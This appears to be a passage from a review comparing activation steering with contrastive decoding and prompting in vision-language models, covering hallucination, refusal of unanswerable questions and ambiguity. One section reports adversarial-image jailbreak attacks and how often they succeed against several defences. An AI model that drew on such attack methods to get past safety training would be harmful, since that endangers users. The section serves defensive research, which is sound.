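| Decoding | Method | MSCOCO | A-OKVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | none | 85.1 | 79.0 | 76.6 |
| Greedy | VCD | 85.2 | 78.9 | 76.5 |
| Greedy | ASD | 88.0 | 85.1 | 83.5 |
| Sampling | none | 81.5 | 76.0 | 73.7 |
| Sampling | VCD | 85.4 | 78.9 | 76.5 |
| Sampling | ASD | 87.2 | 84.6 | 83.2 |

VCD improves sampled answers by 3 to 4 points, making them about as good as greedy answers without VCD, but it has almost no effect on greedy answers. This independently supports the re-examination's argument that VCD helps by making sampling more like greedy decoding. ASD improves accuracy under both kinds of decoding, so its gains are not a by-product of that effect.

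ASD's gains may still depend on the balance of "yes" and "no" answers. Su and colleagues don't report the share of "yes" answers, but we can estimate it from accuracy and F1. With greedy decoding, ASD lowers this share from about 56% to 49% on MSCOCO and from about 73% to 53% on GQA. In this set-up, the unsteered model answers "yes" far too often, and ASD corrects that. On MSCOCO, the steered model answers "yes" for about 11% of absent objects, down from 21%, but also for only 87% of present ones, down from 92%.

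ASD therefore reduces false "yes" answers, unlike VCD. But a simple rule that answered "no" whenever the model was nearly undecided might achieve much of the same reduction, and Su and colleagues did not test one. On GQA, the steered model's 83.5% is still below the 84.8% that Yin, Si and Wang measured without any intervention, so a different prompt or way of reading the answers might have removed the excess "yes" answers without steering.

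Su and colleagues also tested the vector without contrastive decoding. On MSCOCO, plain steering gained up to 1.8 points, compared with 2.9 for ASD. On A-OKVQA and GQA, its gains were much smaller, and accuracy fell by 3 to 3.5 points at a steering strength of 0.5. The contrast therefore seems to matter most on these two datasets. However, Su and colleagues compared strengths on POPE's MSCOCO questions, and the headline figure of 88.0% is the best result from that comparison.

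With ASD, LLaVA-1.5's utility scores rose from 31.1 to 33.8 on MM-Vet and from 35.4% to 38.8% on MMMU. Like VCD, ASD needs a second run of the model. The graphics card can process both runs together, so a 100-token answer took only 12% longer (2.47 seconds instead of 2.21) and a 20-token answer took 19% longer. This works when the card has spare capacity, but on a busy server the second run would take capacity away from other users.

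### Captions

The case for steering over contrastive decoding is stronger for captions than for yes/no questions. The table gives each method's CHAIR_S as a percentage.

| Source | Model | No intervention | VCD | OPERA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 47.0 | 35.8 (VTI) |
| Liu and colleagues | InstructBLIP | 54.0 | 57.0 | 54.0 | 43.4 (VTI) |
| Su and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0 | 47.8 | – | 40.0 (ASD) |
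| Yin, Si and Wang | LLaVA-1.5, greedy | 21.6 | 25.4 | – | – |

VCD improves the result slightly in one of the four comparisons, has no effect in one and worsens it in two. The low scores in the last row probably come from shorter captions, since Huang, Dong and colleagues measured 20.6% with greedy decoding when captions were limited to 64 tokens. Steering lowers CHAIR_S by about 11 to 15 points, far more than VCD or OPERA does on these models.

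With ASD, recall fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%, so the captions still mentioned nearly as many real objects. When Su and colleagues plotted hallucination against the number of tokens generated, ASD's advantage over the other methods was largest beyond about 80 tokens. VTI's captions were about as long as OPERA's (94 and 95 words), so length does not explain VTI's lead in that experiment, although VTI shortened captions more in a later rerun.

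A caption's style can also affect CHAIR. Chen, Li and colleagues had a model continue neutral openings and descriptive ones, which added adjectives and other details but no objects. The continuations were equally long, but CHAIR_S was 20.0% after the neutral openings and 31.7% after the descriptive ones. All the contrastive methods they tested made captions more descriptive under sampling, which could hide a real improvement in how the model chooses objects. Steering during generation also changes words other than object names, so its effect on style could raise or lower CHAIR.

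### What a fair comparison needs

Five controls would remove most of these doubts. Some studies already include several of them:

- **The same decoding for every method.** Su and colleagues tested each method with both greedy decoding and sampling. The published POPE baselines for VTI, ICT and DMAS appear to come from sampling, whatever decoding the steered models used.
- **The share of "yes" answers.** Yin, Si and Wang and Chen, Li and colleagues report it. Liu and colleagues give precision and recall, from which readers can calculate it. A simple rule that shifts the balance between "yes" and "no" would be an even better control.
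- **Caption length and recall.** Liu and colleagues report both for VTI, and Parekh and colleagues do so for L2S, which predicts a vector for each input. The DMAS paper reports neither.
- **Random vectors of the same size.** The experiments on L2S and MAST include them. Those on VTI, ICT and ASD do not.
- **Tuning on separate data.** Gan and colleagues did this, as did Wang and colleagues for ASTRA, but the papers on VTI and DMAS mention no separate data.

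Huang also recommends comparing methods at an equal budget of tokens or time, because a method that can go back and revise a word, as OPERA does, has chances to correct itself that a single pass lacks. Among the steering studies, the one on L2S comes closest to a fair test. It tests random vectors, uses a separate validation set, and reports caption length and recall. But its POPE scores don't include the share of "yes" answers, so a change in that share could explain part of the gain.

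## Steering compared with prompting

The simplest alternative to a steering vector is to tell the model what to do in a prompt. Prompting needs no access to the activations, so it also works on models whose weights are not public. Gan and colleagues point out that in AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025, prompting controlled the behaviour of text-only language models better than steering vectors did.

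Prompting worked less well than steering in one comparison on questions about images and in ASTRA's tests on adversarial images, but the prompts in both were fairly weak. In two studies from late 2026, short instructions usually changed the models' behaviour far more than steering did, and combining the two had the largest effect.

### Short hints for visual questions

For each visual concept, Gan and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 instructions, three at each of ten length limits from 5 to 50 words. One instruction for spatial relations was "Emphasize objects' positions relative to each other." They kept the instruction with the best accuracy on the CV-Bench training questions and put it before each test question.

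On the CV-Bench test questions about spatial relations, the chosen prompt lowered accuracy by 2 points in both PaliGemma2 models and raised it by 2 points in Idefics3. On the five other datasets, prompting raised accuracy by 1.0 point on average, compared with 7.6 points for mean-shift steering. Without CLEVR, the average gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points. The prompt lowered accuracy in 4 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. In one of them, PaliGemma2-3B on What'sUp-A, the 3.4-point drop was statistically significant (p = 0.004).

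Gan and colleagues chose the steering setting from 96 combinations of layer and strength but the prompt from only 30 candidates, so steering had more chances to fit the task. They also chose which tokens to steer for each new dataset, while keeping the prompt the same.

The choice of models may also have put prompting at a disadvantage. PaliGemma2 is designed to take a fixed code, "answer en", before a question, so it may have had little training in following free-form advice. Prompting produced an average gain of 2.0 points in Idefics3, 1.2 in PaliGemma2-10B and −0.1 in PaliGemma2-3B. However, mean-shift steering did better than prompting in Idefics3 too, even when CLEVR is excluded (an average gain of 3.8 points against 1.2).

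A more basic problem is that the models had to answer with a single letter or number, so a model told to emphasise positions could not first write down where each object is. Models that reason at length can do this, and each token they write gives them another pass through the network and another chance to attend to the image. A strong prompt for such a model would ask it to list and locate the objects before answering. Gan and colleagues show that a steering vector works better than a short hint when the model must answer at once. Their experiment does not show whether steering would also work better than step-by-step reasoning, or improve it.

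### A safety reminder against adversarial images

Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA, which steers away from a direction found in adversarial images, with three defences that leave the activations alone:

- **Self-reminder** adds a sentence to the system prompt that reminds the model to answer responsibly. It is the only one of the three that relies on a prompt alone.
- **ECSO** checks the model's answer and, if it seems harmful, replaces the image with a text description and lets the model answer again. The language model inside should then recognise the danger, because its safety training used text.
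- **JailGuard** makes several altered copies of the image and compares the model's answers to them. Large differences between the answers suggest an attack.

The table gives attack success rates (%) on Qwen2-VL for three limits on how much the attacker may change the pixels. Wang and colleagues measured time per token in their toxicity test.

| Defence | Changes up to 16 | Up to 64 | No limit | Time per token |
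|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.27 | 71.82 | 76.36 | 27.4 ms |
| self-reminder | 50.00 | 40.00 | 58.18 | 27.9 ms |
| ECSO | 30.00 | 31.82 | 32.73 | 70.2 ms |
| JailGuard | 19.09 | 21.82 | 15.45 | 245.4 ms |
| ASTRA | 6.06 | 18.18 | 15.45 | 28.0 ms |

ASTRA does much better than the other defenses when the changes to the image are smallest. JailGuard comes close for larger changes and equals ASTRA when they have no limit, but it generates nine responses and takes about nine times as long. ECSO also comes close in one case. On LLaVA-1.5 with changes up to 64, its attack success rate is 14.55% and ASTRA's is 13.64%, a difference of one request in 110.

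The reminder takes almost no extra computation, but half of the attacks with the smallest image changes still succeed. Even the refusal vector from text, which Wang and colleagues consider inadequate, had a lower attack success rate than the reminder in all 12 combinations of model and perturbation limit. The reminder may be weaker partly because Wang and colleagues optimised the adversarial images over hundreds of harmful requests. An image that works with so many texts will probably still work when the system prompt has one more sentence.

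The reminder did better in the toxicity test. For the smallest changes, it lowered Qwen2-VL's score from 50.5% to 30.5%, while the refusal vector lowered it only to 46.1%. But on LLaVA-1.5, the reminder had no effect on toxicity.

This comparison uses one particular reminder, which may not be the best possible prompt. Wang and colleagues tuned ASTRA's strength on validation data but mention no search for a better wording. They give utility scores only for ASTRA and the undefended models, so we can't compare the defences' side effects. They also tested only ASTRA against an attacker who knows how the model is defended.

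### Questions that the image cannot answer

A user may ask what a person in a photograph is thinking, or what colour a hat is when nobody is wearing one. A good model replies that the image doesn't show this. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of encouraging such replies: instructions, further training and a steering vector. It tests two sizes of InternVL3 and one of Qwen2.5-VL on 900 questions about 176 images from MoHoBench, a benchmark of questions that can't be answered from the image.

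The experiment used three instructions. The first was to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence. The second was to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. Since all the questions were harmless, it served as a control for the effect of adding text. The third was to refuse anything that "should not be answered", with no criterion given. Each instruction came either before or after the question, which made seven conditions, including one with no instruction. Another model, Qwen3.5, judged whether each response was an attempted answer or a refusal, and identified the stated reason for each refusal.

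To build the steering vector, Suresh and colleagues ran each model without any instruction on 5,000 other questions of this kind. They subtracted the mean activation on the questions the model answered from the mean on those it refused. This vector involves no harmful requests, unlike the refusal direction that D'Incà and colleagues use in MARS. Suresh and colleagues used 250 separate questions to choose one layer and one steering strength for each model, and kept both for all seven conditions.

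The table gives the percentage of questions that each model refused. The instruction is the one about evidence, placed before the question.

| Model | Neither | Vector only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 2 billion | 13.9 | 21.9 | 40.9 | 49.2 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 26.6 | 31.0 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 34.7 | 39.9 | 65.0 | 74.7 |

The instruction raised refusals by 27 to 39 points, and the steering vector alone raised them by 4 to 8. The vector also added 4 to 10 points when the model already had the instruction, so its effect is at least partly separate from the instruction's. The vector raised refusals in all 21 combinations of model and condition, by 1.1 to 15.1 points, and all but one of these increases were statistically significant.

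Steering increased refusals most in the smaller InternVL3 when the instruction about evidence followed the question, from 33.3% to 48.4%. When the instruction came first, refusals rose from 40.9% to 49.2%, so steering reduced the difference between the two positions from 7.6 to 0.8 percentage points. Moving the instruction would be easier than steering, though, and can increase refusals more. In Qwen2.5-VL, putting it after the question raised refusals from 65.0% to 79.9%, a larger gain than steering produced in any condition for this model.

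#### Random and shuffled vectors

Suresh and colleagues compared their vector with two others of the same length. One was random, and they made the other by shuffling the labels "answered" and "refused" among questions of the same category before computing the difference. Because the shuffled vector comes from the same activations, it tests whether the distinction between answering and refusing matters, or whether any difference between groups of these questions would work as well.

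Neither the random vector nor the shuffled vector raised refusals in any model, with or without the evidence instruction. The refusal rate was 5 to 12 points higher with the real vector than with these controls. This is good evidence that the vector's direction matters, although the experiment included only one control vector of each kind per model.

In the smaller InternVL3 with the instruction, the random vector changed about 5% of responses from an answer to a refusal and almost 9% from a refusal to an answer. Disturbing the model can thus change many responses without making it more cautious overall.

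#### Further training

Training on 10,000 examples had by far the largest effect, but the effect depended on the method. After supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given responses, the three models refused 88% to 95% of the questions without any instruction. But many of these responses were confused. In the smaller InternVL3, 28% contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer. SimPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, raised refusals by only 1 to 6 points, less than the steering vector did in each model.

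#### More refusals or better judgement?

Refusing more of these questions helps only if the model still answers the ones it can. Suresh and colleagues checked this with 704 requests to describe an image, and no steered model refused any of them. Accuracy on MMMU changed by less than half a point.

The description requests are too easy a test. After fine-tuning, the models that refused 88% to 95% of the unanswerable questions refused none of the description requests. A model could therefore pass this test and still refuse many specific questions that the image answers. Instructions carry this risk too. Gupta and Chakraborty's instruction to abstain when uncertain made Qwen3-VL decline many questions it could have answered correctly.

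Some results suggest that steering and prompting both work partly by making models more likely to refuse in general. The instruction without a criterion doesn't mention the image, yet it raised refusals in the smaller InternVL3 by 41 points, compared with 27 for the instruction about evidence. When the vector turned an answer into a refusal, the refusal cited missing evidence in 43% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and condition. Most of the other refusals gave no clear reason.

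### Ambiguous questions

Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AMBISTEER*, tested clear questions as well as ambiguous ones, such as "What is the man holding?" for a picture with several men. The model should either ask which man the user means or give an answer for each man. If there is only one man, it should just answer. They built their vectors from pairs of responses to the same question, one that acknowledges the ambiguity and one that picks a single man, and steered layers 20 to 24 of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2. The prompt was a one-sentence instruction for handling ambiguous questions.

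Steering alone had little effect on how often the models asked for clarification. Qwen3-VL asked for it on 3% of the ambiguous questions with the vector, 44% with the prompt and 92% with both. Using both also had the largest effect in the other two models, and on the second task, where the model should list the possible answers.

A vector can have little effect alone and a large effect with a prompt, even if it multiplies the odds of a clarifying question by the same factor in both cases. Suppose that factor is 15. Without a prompt, steering would raise the rate from 0.2% (odds of 1 to 500) to 3%. With the prompt, it would raise the rate from 44% (0.79 to 1) to 92% (11.8 to 1). These figures match Qwen3-VL's results, although Riedler and colleagues used a somewhat higher strength with the prompt. On this account, the vector amplifies a tendency that the prompt has to create first. In the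 study by Suresh and colleagues, the models already refused some questions without an instruction, so steering had a visible effect on its own. It multiplied the odds of a refusal by 1.2 to 1.7, with or without the evidence instruction.

When given both the prompt and the steering vector, the models asked for clarification or listed several answers for 86% of the ambiguous questions, but also for 66% of the clear ones. Averaged over models and tasks, they responded appropriately 59.0% of the time, slightly less than the 61.6% with the prompt alone. A model that treated every question as ambiguous would score 50%.

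AmbiSteer therefore uses a linear classifier to predict from Qwen3-VL's activations whether a question is ambiguous. The method adds the vector when the classifier predicts ambiguity and subtracts it otherwise, keeping the prompt in both cases. This raised the share of appropriate responses to 77.0%, compared with 56.2% when a coin flip chose between adding and subtracting. The classifier was right 77% of the time on the clarification task and 94% on the other. On the clarification task, most remaining errors occurred where the classifier was wrong.

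Riedler and colleagues did not test a simpler method without steering, in which the classifier adds the prompt only when a question seems ambiguous. This would probably fall short for Qwen3-VL on the clarification task, because the model asked a clarifying question in only 44% of the ambiguous cases when prompted. Molmo2 follows the prompt much more reliably, so the simpler method might work nearly as well as steering for that model.

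Responding in the right form also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On the task of listing possible answers, a human annotator checked each model's responses to 50 ambiguous questions. For each model, 26 to 31 responses listed several possibilities and described the image correctly, while another 9 to 16 listed several but contained factual errors.

### Comparisons that are still missing

These two studies show that a vector can strengthen the effect of an instruction in six recent models. Both examined how a model responds when it should not simply answer, and used short instructions. Suresh and colleagues tried one wording for each of their three policies, and neither study tested a longer prompt with worked examples. A better prompt might therefore provide some of what the vector adds.

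For perception, Gan and colleagues tested prompts and vectors only separately. Their best vectors for spatial relations often worked by changing the activations of the question's words. A prompt also influences those activations, so the two effects might overlap.

For jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues did not combine the self-reminder with ASTRA. The closest evidence comes from SafeSteer, where a safety prefix at the start of the answer stopped most attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and steering stopped most of the rest. This suggests that text and steering vectors can also complement each other against jailbreaks, although writing the start of the model's answer is a stronger intervention than putting a reminder in the system prompt.

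The object hallucination comparisons discussed earlier tested steering against contrastive decoding, OPERA and other steering vectors, but not against a carefully written instruction. Wording can matter a great deal. When Li, Du and colleagues gave LLaVA two similar instructions, CHAIR_S differed between them by more than most of the steering methods changed it. Much of that difference probably came from caption length, so a useful test would ask the model to mention only objects it can clearly see, and compare the result with steering at equal length and recall.
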